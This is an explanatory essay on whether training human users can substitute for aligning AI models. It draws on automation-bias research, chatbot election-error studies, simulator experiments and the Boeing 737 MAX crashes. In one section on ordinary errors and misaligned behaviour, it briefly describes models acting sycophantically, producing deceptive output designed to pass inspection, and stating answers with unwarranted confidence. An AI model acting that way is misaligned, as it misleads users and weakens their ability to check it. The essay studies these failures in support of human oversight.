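# Can Training Human Users Substitute for Aligning the AI Model?

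## Automation bias, user training and model alignment

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of checking for oneself. Psychologists first studied it in flight simulators, and it now affects people who get diagnoses, summaries or computer code from AI systems. One proposed remedy is to teach users how AI systems fail so that they will catch the failures. Another is alignment, which means making a model behave as its developers and users intend, including being honest and staying within its task. Hospitals, schools and companies that buy AI systems can usually train their staff but cannot alter the model, so it matters to them how far training can substitute for alignment.

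In June 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, asked six leading models questions such as when to vote. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports that Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the date of the US midterm elections as 4 November instead of 3 November. A voter who relied on that answer would have arrived a day late. Meta could have prevented this by correcting the model or the data it draws on. The app's designers could instead have left the model alone and put a link to the state election office beside every answer about dates, or the voter could have looked the date up.

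Each of these leaves gaps. OpenAI and Anthropic had arranged partnerships to supply their chatbots with trusted election information, yet *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) reports significant errors when the Washington Post had six chatbots produce more than 3,000 voter guides. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that in an October sample 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and that 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. De la Fuente and colleagues found no clear relation between accuracy and the number or type of sources a model cited, except that answers with no citations were complete only about a third of the time. Voters could therefore usefully learn to distrust answers without sources, but they would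 be wrong to assume that citations make an answer safe to rely on.

### How users go wrong, and how to count it

The voter who turns up on 4 November makes a commission error, which means following wrong automated advice. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not report it. In the same chatbot test, about 16% of the English answers to ordinary voter questions could lead to omission errors because they were correct at the core but left out something useful, such as a deadline or an alternative way to prove identity. A voter could lose a vote that way without reading a false sentence. Omission errors look harder to prevent through training, since nothing on the screen gives the user a reason for doubt.

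Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, use the same two categories and add that in severe cases people trust the system over the evidence in front of them. In one of their examples, which does not involve AI, a faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters because people found it easier to believe that hundreds of them were stealing than that the software was wrong.

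Complacency means checking an automated system less than its known reliability warrants. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, links it to divided attention. It appears when other tasks compete with monitoring, in experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not cure it. In 2016 Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, wrote in an email quoted by Kahn and colleagues that while testing the company's Autopilot he had driven past exits "because I was immersed in emails or calls". McNeill probably did not need training on what Autopilot could and could not do. Changing the work itself may help more in such cases. According to *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, handing control back to the operator at intervals can prevent the decline in monitoring.

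Overreliance is accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, argue that it is a behaviour rather than a feeling. People can distrust a system and still use its answer because they are short of time, so a questionnaire about trust does not measure overreliance.

The pass-through rate measures the share of an AI system's errors that its user accepts or fails to notice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions more accurately with a language model (82.6%) than without one (70.8%). But when a physician had been right alone and the model's advice was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time, so about 35% of those errors passed through. The full pass-through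 rate is probably higher, because this figure excludes cases in which the physician would have been wrong without the model and so had no right answer to keep.

Researchers disagree about whether to count wrong answers accepted by users who had not started out right. Of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), ten counted every wrong answer that the user ended up accepting, and another ten counted only those where the user had started out right. Two experiments can therefore report different rates for the same behaviour.

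If a model's error rate is *e* and the user fails to catch a share *p* of the wrong answers (the pass-through rate), then a share *e* × *p* of all answers misleads the user. Work on the model lowers *e*, while user training is mostly an attempt to lower *p*.

### Ordinary errors and misaligned behaviour

A mistaken diagnosis is an ordinary error because the developer wanted the right answer and the model failed to produce it. Misaligned behaviour departs from what developers or users intend. It includes deception, acting outside the task, and sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with or please the user even when this makes its answers less accurate.

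The distinction between them is not always clear. De la Fuente and colleagues criticise the "false certainty" of the election answers, meaning flat statements about rules that were conditional or had recently changed. Giving an outdated rule is an ordinary error, but giving it with unwarranted confidence is closer to a failure of honesty. That confidence comes partly from how companies train the models. Ibrahim and colleagues point to evidence that the reward signals used in training favour certainty over accuracy, and that human raters often prefer a confident answer whether or not it is correct.

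User training may work differently on each kind of failure. A physician can check a mistaken diagnosis against medical knowledge that did not come from the model. Sycophancy weakens this check because the output agrees with what the user already believed, so the user sees no reason to object. Deceptive output is even harder to catch because it is designed to pass inspection. An AI agent, which carries out a task by taking many actions itself, such as running code or using websites, can go wrong in a step that the user never looks at.

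Some early evidence on flattery comes from *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), in which 60 people did survival ranking exercises with an AI assistant before and after a lesson in prompting. After the lesson, the assistant copied their wrong rankings less often, but their mistakes still appeared in its advice. Such training acts partly on *e*, by changing what people type, and partly on their readiness to doubt the reply.

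### What counts as training

A user-side intervention is any measure that changes what the user knows, sees or must do without changing the model. Examples include the link to the election office and a required second click before an AI agent sends an email. Training is a user-side intervention that changes what the user knows and can do, and it takes several forms.

The simplest kind of user training is a warning, such as the note under a chat window that the system can make mistakes. The reference list of *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) includes a randomised trial that, going by its title, found that such warnings fail. An instruction to verify gives the user something to do, such as checking the state's own website before acting on a date. Practice with failures lets users see the system make errors before an error matters, so they learn what one looks like at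 the moment of decision and not only, as with a warning, that errors exist.

AI literacy courses are the most general form of user training. AI literacy is knowledge of what AI systems can do, how they fail and how to check them. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) uses a similar definition from Long and Magerko (2020), a set of competencies for understanding AI, evaluating it critically and working with it. The study predicts that more literate students will use AI just as much but verify more of its output. Most courses are meant to produce this behaviour, but a knowledge test at the end of the course cannot confirm that they do.

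### Helping, complementing, replacing

People who recommend training users can mean that it helps, that it complements work on the model, or that it can replace that work. Evidence that training helps is often used to argue that it can replace work on the model.

To show that training helps, a researcher has to compare trained and untrained people on the same system and measure both how often they catch AI errors and how often they leave correct output alone. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) makes measuring both a rule for tests. A course that taught the physicians to reject every AI answer, for example, would reduce their pass-through rate to zero but return their accuracy to 70.8%.

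Researchers also have to measure decisions, because opinions can change while decisions stay the same. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a study of "inoculation", a lesson that prepares people for an unreliable source. The lesson lowered people's general trust in AI as a source of information, which would have looked like success in a survey alone, but it did not reduce the influence of specific false content on their reasoning.

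Training complements model-side work if it helps users deal with the errors that remain after the developer has finished. Engineers call this layered approach defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains it with the example of infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing each fail some of the time but together cut infections substantially. The layers have to fail independently for this to work well, and they may not. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that as models become more capable, their remaining errors become more convincing and harder to detect. In the notation above, *p* may rise as *e* falls, so a course that worked on the obvious mistakes of last year's model may do little against the more convincing ones of its successor. A study could test whether training complements model improvements by checking whether trained users of an improved model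 do better than untrained users of the same model. The election studies cannot settle this because they measured the chatbots' answers, which establishes that errors remain, but did not measure what voters did with those answers.

Replacement is a much stricter standard, because trained users of the uncorrected model would have to do at least as well as untrained users of the corrected one. A good average would not be enough. The comparison would have to include everyone who uses the system, even people whose lesson was a year ago, and it would have to cover rare and severe errors and misaligned behaviour that the user has little chance of seeing. A correction to Muse Spark reaches every voter who asks it for the date, including those who never attended a lesson or have forgotten it. A hospital with fifty doctors and one diagnostic tool might train all of them, so replacement is at least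 conceivable there for ordinary errors, but it is very hard to see how it could work for a public chatbot.

### The case for training users

Ibrahim and colleagues nonetheless make a serious argument for interventions aimed at users. They trace overreliance to the model (sycophancy, confident phrasing, human-like language), the system around it (explanations, interface design, the presence or absence of friction) and the user (limited time and attention, past experience, cognitive biases). Mitigation can start at any of these levels, and users in a hurry could still rely too much on a perfectly candid model.

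At the user level, the paper proposes education about how AI systems work, what they can do and where they fail, tailored to what people already know. This education can target some specific misconceptions. Many users do not realise that a model's explanation of its answer may not reflect how it reached that answer. People also generalise badly from one task to another, so when a model writes an excellent letter, they assume it is good at arithmetic or law too. Published test scores do not correct this because a figure such as 85% on an academic benchmark means nothing to most users. The paper instead suggests plain reports of what to expect from a model on everyday tasks.

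These proposals exist because no available model is free of error. Ibrahim and colleagues recall the lawyers who filed a court brief containing six non-existent cases generated by a language model. Those lawyers could have caught the error by looking up the citations. Developers also cannot simply certify that the work on a model is complete. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that nobody can directly measure the alignment of a sufficiently advanced AI, so researchers must rely on proxies such as honesty evaluations and judge how much they mean. This is a reason to keep a competent person in a position to object, but it gives less reason to expect that person to succeed. The same paper warns that some future alignment arguments may be too hard for humans to follow.

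Kahn and colleagues reach a similar position by studying accidents. They count hundreds of incidents in which organisations deployed automated systems without adequate user training, clear communication about the systems' limits, or policies for use. They recommend qualification standards for users, but also conclude that a human in the loop cannot prevent every accident.

Ibrahim and colleagues do not claim that training can replace alignment. They expect education to bring diminishing returns where a system's design encourages overreliance, and they want changes to models and interfaces as well. Their position paper does not include a trial showing that users who receive the proposed education accept fewer wrong answers. Older research on automation is less encouraging. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions".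 Even if training cannot prevent the bias, it may still be able to halve it, which would be very valuable.

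## Simulator experiments: warnings compared with practice on failures

Two series of laboratory experiments test the claim in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training cannot prevent automation bias. In the first, which NASA funded in the 1990s, students flew simulated flights with a computer that told them what to do. In the second, which psychologists in Berlin ran in the 2000s, students looked after the air supply of a simulated spacecraft. Both teams deliberately built errors into the automation, so they knew how many each person could have caught.

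### What an imperfect aid adds and costs

Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They followed a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters told its users that the aid was imperfect and that the map and gauges were always right.

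People with the aid responded correctly to 88.67% of events on average, and people without it to 83.68%. On the six events that the aid missed, the order reversed. Its users overlooked 2.44 of them on average, while people working without it overlooked only 0.18. (Elsewhere the report puts the users' accuracy on these events at 65%, which would mean 2.1 misses, but only 2.44 is consistent with their overall score.)

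On the 88 events that the aid handled properly, its users averaged about 11 more correct responses than the unaided group. They lost about two elsewhere by overlooking events the aid missed and about four by following its wrong instructions, for a net gain of five. A buyer who looked only at the total would be right to prefer the aid, but would not learn that it introduced errors that unaided people hardly ever made.

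Overestimating the aid's reliability does not explain these errors. Its users estimated that it caught about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. They still made an average of 3.92 of the six possible commission errors, and 23% of them followed all six wrong instructions. It would have been false to teach them that the aid was less reliable than they thought.

Participants who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the map and gauges made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). Because they answered the questionnaire after flying, some may have been describing how they had just behaved. Still, the result suggests that training should focus on what people do while the aid is running, since correcting their opinion of it would have achieved little here.

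### Three lessons, a partner and a prompt

Skitka's second experiment compared three kinds of training. 144 students flew four flights, 48 of them alone and the rest in pairs, and the aid again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. The experimenters told all of the students that the aid could fail. They told the first group, which got the normal training, that they *could* check its instructions against the map and gauges. They told the second group that they *must* check every instruction. They gave the third group the same order and also explained automation bias, including people's tendency to over-rely on such aids, the omission and commission errors that result, and how to avoid both. Half of the participants also saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every instruction from the aid.

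Commission errors averaged 3.84 out of six after the normal training, 3.31 after the order to verify and 2.59 after the lesson on automation bias. The lesson produced reliably fewer errors than either alternative, and about a third fewer than the normal training, which is a good result for a short talk. The order to verify had no demonstrable effect without the explanation, and neither did the prompt on the screen. Even right after the lesson, people still followed 43% of the automation's wrong instructions, with accurate gauges in front of them.

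Omission errors averaged 1.85 out of six, and none of the lessons changed them, even though the lesson on bias included advice to watch the gauges when the aid was silent. The reason is probably timing. When a wrong instruction arrives, a person who remembers the lesson can check the gauge before pressing the button. But there is no prompt when the aid misses an event, so to catch it the person has to keep watching the gauges through long stretches in which nothing happens, while also steering.

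Working in pairs did not help either. In their journal article, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that pairs and individuals were equally likely to overlook events that the aid had missed and to follow its wrong instructions. The co-pilots were busy with multiplication problems, which stood in for the navigation and radio work that keeps real co-pilots busy. Skitka's report discusses social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone, and cites an older study in which people made more than twice as many errors on a watching task in groups of three as they did alone. Organisations that ask two employees to approve an AI system's output should therefore not assume that this doubles the chance of catching an error.

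In a parallel study at NASA's Ames Research Center, researchers tested professional pilots in two-person crews, and Skitka reports that automation bias remained a problem. The study did not include pilots flying alone, so it cannot show how much difference the second pilot made.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers had earlier tested pilots who flew "glass-cockpit" aircraft, which have computer screens in place of most traditional dials. Trying to make some of the pilots feel more accountable for their performance had no significant effect on errors. But when the researchers regrouped the pilots by how accountable they reported feeling, those who felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. Careful people may simply be more likely to feel accountable, so the finding does not show that feeling accountable makes pilots careful. It is also discouraging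 for trainers, because the researchers could not instill the helpful attitude that some pilots already had.

### Practising with an aid that fails

The NASA lessons described failures in words, whereas Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues in Berlin studied what happened when trainees experienced failures themselves. Their participants supervised AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system that normally keeps oxygen, pressure and other values within range automatically. When a valve leaks or a sensor breaks, an automated aid raises an alarm, offers a diagnosis and recommends a repair. The operator can check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but has to click on each reading to see it, and the reading disappears after ten seconds. Researchers can therefore use the log of clicks to see what each person looked at before deciding.

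Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), trained 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded for ignoring the procedure. They warned all the students that the diagnostic aid might fail and told them to cross-check it. For half the students, the aid then worked perfectly throughout training. For the other half, it failed to report two of the ten faults, and the experimenter made sure they knew this by giving feedback after each training unit.

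The students then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and gave a false diagnosis for the last. At the first missed alarm, 80% of the students who had only heard the warning failed to notice the problem before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18.2% of those who had practised with missed alarms. Practice also led students to check more readings while the aid was reporting nothing. In the two minutes before each of the early faults, those who had practised opened about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 in the other group.

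At the second missed alarm, the difference had almost disappeared, with 18.2% of the practised group and 22.2% of the warned group overlooking it. By then the warned students had experienced a missed alarm during the task, and they seem to have learned about as much from it as the others had learned from training.

This kind of practice may therefore be valuable mainly because it moves a person's first failure from the job to the classroom, where nobody gets hurt. That is a large benefit if the first failure could kill someone, but a smaller one if the tool makes small mistakes every day. Users of such a tool will gain the same experience without a course, provided they find out about the mistakes, such as a chatbot's wrong answers.

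### Why the benefit stays with the function that failed

The same students did much worse at the last fault. About 74% accepted the false diagnosis and ordered the wrong repair, and those who had practised with missed alarms did no better than those who had only heard a warning. Practice had not made students check the aid's earlier diagnoses more thoroughly either. On average, both groups opened about 60% of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis.

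Earlier work in the same laboratory, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, had found the opposite pattern when the aid gave false diagnoses during training. Trainees afterwards checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only heard that failures might occur, but they did not look at the system more often while the aid was reporting no fault.

Missed alarms and false diagnoses call for different habits, and practicing one habit does not train the other. People who experience missed alarms learn that a fault can occur without an alarm, so they check the readings between alarms. Experiencing false diagnoses teaches them to compare each diagnosis with the readings after an alarm sounds. The students trained on missed alarms also had good reason to keep trusting the aid's diagnoses, because it had correctly diagnosed every fault it reported.

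Researchers who study simple alarms similarly distinguish reliance (taking no precautions while the alarm is silent) from compliance (acting when it sounds). Bahner and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about whether the two are independent. They also cite an earlier study in which distrust of one function spread to others. With only 23 students in their own experiment, they could easily have missed a small effect of this kind.

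Bahner and colleagues consider this selectivity desirable, because a person who rejected a whole system over one weak part would lose a lot of good advice. They conclude that training should include failures of every automated function. That is feasible for an aid with two functions, but a general-purpose AI model has no comparable list, and even its developers do not know all the ways it fails. If people learn about AI models as these students learned about the aid, practice in spotting invented citations will do little to protect them from flattery or from answers that omit a deadline.

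### One false diagnosis at the start

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) describes a larger test with false diagnoses. Before the experiment, 88 engineering students practiced for about four hours on one day and took a skills test on another. The researchers told all the students that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable and that they should always cross-check it. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis in the experiment was wrong. The aid then gave everyone either five or twenty correct diagnoses before a final false one.

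Two of the 44 students who had experienced the early failure (4.5%) accepted the final false diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not (20.4%). That is a reduction of more than three-quarters, but it is based on only 11 errors. With one more error in the first group, the difference would not have been significant at the usual threshold in the researchers' test. The effect is probably real, because it is in the same direction as in the missed-alarm experiment, but its size is very uncertain.

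The researchers also tracked trust and checking over time in the two groups that worked longest. Trust fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Checking did not drop back as trust recovered. Across the session, students who had seen the early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for those who had not.

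A trainer who measured only trust would have concluded that the lesson was wearing off, even though its effect on behaviour persisted. The "inoculation" lesson, by contrast, lowered trust but did not reduce the influence of false content.

### Why a failure teaches more than a warning

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reported the same experiment in full and explained the results with two feedback loops. In the first, good advice from the aid leads the operator to trust it a little more and check it a little less. Usually nothing bad happens, so the operator has saved some effort and is more likely to skip the check next time. Other researchers have called this "learned carelessness". A warning at the start of the session does not interrupt the loop, because each correct diagnosis afterwards gives the operator another reason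 to think checking is a waste of time.

The second loop starts when the aid fails. The operator then trusts it less, checks it more and finds that checking can be worthwhile. Manzey and colleagues argue that this loop is much stronger than the first, since a single failure can undo the trust built by many successes.

A failure in AutoCAMS also has consequences that a warning lacks. If the operator orders the wrong repair, the alarm stays red and the operator has to control the affected system by hand until a correct repair is complete. The operator also sees a real false diagnosis next to the readings that contradict it, and so learns what to look for. None of the experiments separated these factors, so it is unclear whether the consequences of the failure, the example it provides or the surprise contributes most to the effect of the practice.

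The evidence for the first loop is weaker. If a run of successes made people careless, students who had seen twenty correct diagnoses should have accepted the final, false diagnosis more often than students who had seen five. Instead, 11.4% of them accepted it, compared with 13.6% of the students who had seen five. Among students with no early failure, the gap was wider in the same direction, at 13.6% after twenty correct diagnoses and 27.3% after five, though with 22 people in each group this may be chance. Two hours may be too short for carelessness to develop, or the extra practice may have made the students better at the task.

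### Looking without seeing

Of the 11 students who accepted the final false diagnosis, six had skipped at least one reading they needed. The other five had opened all the readings they needed and still accepted it.

Manzey and colleagues saw the same thing in an earlier experiment with 56 students, 42 of whom worked with an aid. When the aid gave a false diagnosis, 18 of the 42 followed it, and 11 of those 18 had opened every reading needed to refute it. The problem was not too difficult for the students, since 13 of the 14 who worked without an aid identified the same fault correctly.

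The click logs suggested an explanation. Students who rejected the false diagnosis had spent longer on each reading than when the aid was right, as if they had noticed something did not fit. Students who accepted it had spent no longer than usual. So in the later experiment, with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student made the final decision and asked what the readings had shown.

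Four of the five students who had opened everything could not recall the readings correctly. Three reported that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, which would have supported the aid's diagnosis, but it had been much lower. The fourth could not recall how two of the readings related to each other. Only one of the 11 students who erred knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he could not clearly explain why he had followed it anyway. By contrast, only four of the 77 students who rejected the false diagnosis could not recall all the readings they had needed.

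Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing" and compare it to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something they are looking at. On their account, the students learned a routine for checking and kept following it, but gradually stopped paying attention to the readings. Someone in this state opens the right display, expects a normal value and moves on. The pilots Mosier and colleagues tested may have done something similar. When explaining their decisions, they tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there.

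Alternatively, some students may have seen the low value and then misremembered it to fit their choice, because the researchers questioned them after they had decided. The viewing times from the earlier experiment count against this, since those students did not pause over the contradictory readings. But the direct evidence about what people saw comes from only five students.

An instruction to verify is weak protection against this kind of error, because the person has already obeyed it. A hospital could require doctors to open the patient's test results before accepting an AI diagnosis and confirm from its records that they did. In the experiment with 56 students, such an audit would have cleared 11 of the 18 people who got the answer wrong. Checking exercises may work better if they contain real contradictions at unpredictable times, so that trainees have to compare the values.

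Students also checked less thoroughly when checking took more effort. When two readings were enough to verify a diagnosis, they completed 97.6% of the necessary steps. For the most complex faults, where they also had to adjust the system and watch the effect, they completed 91.1%. The shortfall was largest among students whose aid would carry out the whole repair once they confirmed the diagnosis. These students generally opened the readings but skipped the adjustments. They were no more likely than the other aided students to accept the false diagnosis, but the result shows that the design of the aid can affect how much people check even when they have all had the same warning.

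### Can training prevent automation bias?

The 2010 review's claim is close to the truth if preventing automation bias means eliminating it. In the Berlin training experiments, only one subgroup made no commission errors. Its 22 students met their second false diagnosis after just five correct ones. Of the 22 students who had a longer run of correct diagnoses between the two false ones, two made the error.

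The experiments contradict the claim if it means that training makes no useful difference. The lesson on automation bias reduced commission errors by a third, and practice with a particular failure reduced later errors of the same kind by more than three-quarters. Manzey, who co-wrote the review, does not appear to have meant that, since he and his colleagues cite the review in the 2012 paper to support giving operators practical experience of automation failures.

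The review also groups training with instructions, although the two performed very differently here. Its pessimism fits the results for instructions well, since neither the order to verify nor the on-screen prompt had a measurable effect, and every student in Berlin who made an error had heard a warning. It fits the results for practice with failures much less well, since practice can substantially lower the pass-through rate *p* for failures that trainees have met, though there is no sign that it lowers *p* for other failures.

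It is harder to judge how far these results apply outside the laboratory. Almost all the participants were students, who had little to lose from an error. Professionals have more at stake, although the pilots showed the bias too. The samples were small, and results varied greatly between similar experiments. The share of Berlin students who accepted a false diagnosis ranged from 12.5% in the study with 88 students to about 75% in the missed-alarm study. A trainer therefore cannot count on getting the same improvement as any one of these experiments.

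Participants also faced the critical failures within hours of their lesson or first failure, and nobody tested them again weeks or months later. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that they had to compress a process that normally takes months or years into a few hours. The aids also failed far more often than a system in everyday use might. In the missed-alarm experiment, the aid failed on two of the 10 training faults and three of the 14 that followed. An operator whose system fails once a year would get far fewer reminders to check it and have far more time to lose the habit.

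Finally, all of these participants had a reliable way to catch the error. The NASA students knew that their gauges were always right, and the Berlin students had spent hours learning to diagnose faults without the aid. Training could therefore focus on getting people to use evidence they already had and understood. Someone who asks an AI system about an unfamiliar disease or area of law may have nothing reliable to compare the answer with, and may not recognise evidence that contradicts it.

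## The Boeing 737 MAX: relying on pilots to correct a faulty system

The pilots who flew the Boeing 737 MAX had far more at stake than the participants in the NASA and Berlin experiments, but knew less about the automation they were supposed to correct. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard. On both flights, software pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a false reading. Boeing had assumed that pilots would deal with such a fault within seconds.

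### How one sensor could trigger MCAS repeatedly

The MAX is a version of the older 737 NG with larger engines, which Boeing mounted higher and farther forward. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the US, reviewed the design after the crashes. It reported that the new engines made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow in some unusual manoeuvres, such as approaching a stall (FAA, 2020). Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to correct this. When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air becomes too large, MCAS tilts the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It operates only when the pilots are flying by hand with the flaps retracted.

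The MAX has two sensors that measure this angle, but the original MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly reported a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down in level flight.

Pilots could stop this with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, which also move the stabiliser. But when they released the switches, MCAS reset, and if the sensor reading was still high, it pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount regardless of its current position, so any movement the pilots did not reverse added up. Eventually they could no longer hold the nose up with the control column. To end the cycle, they had to cut power to the stabiliser's motor with two cutout switches, then adjust the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand.

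Boeing had an earlier, safer version of MCAS on a military tanker. It used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and pilots could override it by pulling back on the stick, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation.

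### The four-second assumption

Manufacturers must classify each possible failure by how dangerous it would be, and the class determines how much protection they must build in. Boeing classified an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing based this classification on the assumptions that pilots would readily recognise the resulting movement, counter it immediately with the normal controls, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser if it continued. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to make these assumptions.

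Boeing also tested the failure in a simulator. According to an internal document quoted by the House Committee, the typical reaction time was about four seconds, and taking longer than ten seconds to react was "catastrophic" because the pilot could not stop the aircraft from gaining too much speed.

The second figure came from a 2012 session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* quotes an email from that November in which one Boeing employee asked another whether "pilot training/knowledge" of the system would make the response quick enough. The colleague, who had reacted faster in his own session, replied that this needed more analysis. Boeing repeated the ten-second result in six updates of its document between 2015 and 2018 but never gave it to the FAA, whose rules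 did not require Boeing to do so.

Because even a test pilot responded slowly, Boeing should have tested more people before relying on a typical response time. One result does not show how often airline pilots would be slow, and a four-second average offers little reassurance if a tenth of pilots need twelve seconds.

The tests were also easier than the real emergency. The NTSB found that Boeing had simulated the stabiliser's movement without the sensor failure that might cause it. In flight, the same faulty sensor set off the stick shaker, a device that rattles the control column to warn of a stall, as well as warnings that the speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit didn't match. Boeing had therefore measured how quickly pilots could recognise one problem by itself, when in practice they would have to pick it out from several.

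Even the stabiliser's movement was an ambiguous cue, because the 737 has another automatic function, speed trim, that also moves the stabiliser during manual flight. Indonesian investigators quoted by the House Committee thought a crew unaware of MCAS might mistake its action for speed trim. Boeing expected pilots to recognise continuous movement as a runaway stabiliser, but MCAS stopped and started again.

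In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the maximum stabiliser movement per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Part of this increase only made up for the stabiliser's weaker effect at low speed. Aviation Week writes that Boeing failed to re-run its safety assessments on the new version, but the NTSB records that pilots tried it in a motion simulator and that Boeing left the classification unchanged.

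### Keeping MCAS out of the training

Boeing relied on pilots to respond quickly while trying to keep their training short. One of its main goals for the MAX was for 737 NG pilots to need no more than "Level B" training, which an airline can give through lectures or a computer course, without a simulator. According to CBS News' *House panel blasts Boeing and FAA over fatal 737 Max crashes*, simulator training could have cost Boeing up to $400 million under its contract with Southwest Airlines alone.

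In 2013 a group of Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS, and warned in the minutes that presenting it as a new function could have a "greater certification and training impact". They planned to use the name MCAS internally and to describe it to outsiders as an addition to speed trim. On 30 March 2016, a few hours after senior managers had approved the more powerful version, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual and training material. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the House Committee could not establish whether Boeing's pilot did.

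Boeing disputes that it hid the system, and says its employees repeatedly told regulators and airlines about MCAS, naming it and describing it as new. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told the committee that the manuals should contain what pilots need to fly the aircraft, not every detail of its systems. Pilots cannot memorise everything, so this principle is reasonable, but it fits MCAS badly because Boeing's safety case depended on pilots correcting a failure of that system almost at once.

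### Three flights with the same fault

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX flew from Denpasar to Jakarta with a replacement sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated, so that it read about 20 degrees higher than the sensor on the other side. The stick shaker rattled for the whole flight, and MCAS pushed the nose down several times. The crew countered each movement, realised that the aircraft was trimming itself, and used the cutout switches to turn off the trim motor. The captain switched the motor back on, saw the problem return almost immediately, and switched the motor off again. The pilots trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

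The captain reported some of the warnings to maintenance staff, but not the movement of the stabiliser or the use of the cutout switches. Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft the next morning, and the new crew did not know what had solved the problem. They trimmed the nose back up after each MCAS command. They also extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from operating. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew did not fully counter the last few commands, and the aircraft crashed into the sea with 189 people on board.

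The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November, nine days after the crash. It told pilots that a faulty sensor could cause repeated nose-down movements, listed the signs, and instructed them to follow the existing runaway-stabiliser procedure and leave the switches in the cutout position for the rest of the flight. The directive did not mention MCAS. Boeing named the system in a message to airlines three days later.

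On 10 March 2019, the left sensor of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 suddenly read 59 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds. Flight data in the NTSB report show that the captain began to trim the nose back up about 12 seconds after MCAS started, three seconds after it stopped, although he may have pulled on the column sooner. He reversed only part of the first MCAS command. After a second command, the crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them.

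This was the main step in the directive, but it left the aircraft out of trim, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. They tried to correct the trim by hand, but Aviation Week explains that the force of the air on the stabiliser made the wheel hard to turn. About half a minute before impact, the data show two brief electric trim inputs, so the motor was probably on again. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and the crash killed all 157 people on board.

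The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after satellite data and wreckage had pointed to a link between the crashes.

### Were the crews to blame?

Some evidence supports people who put more weight on the pilots' skill. *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* (Creedy, 2019) reports that Indonesia's investigators found pilot errors alongside failures in design, certification and maintenance, and listed nine contributing factors. According to *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019), they concluded that Boeing set off a chain of events that would not have ended in disaster without the other factors. The Ethiopian crew apparently turned the motor back on, contrary to the directive.

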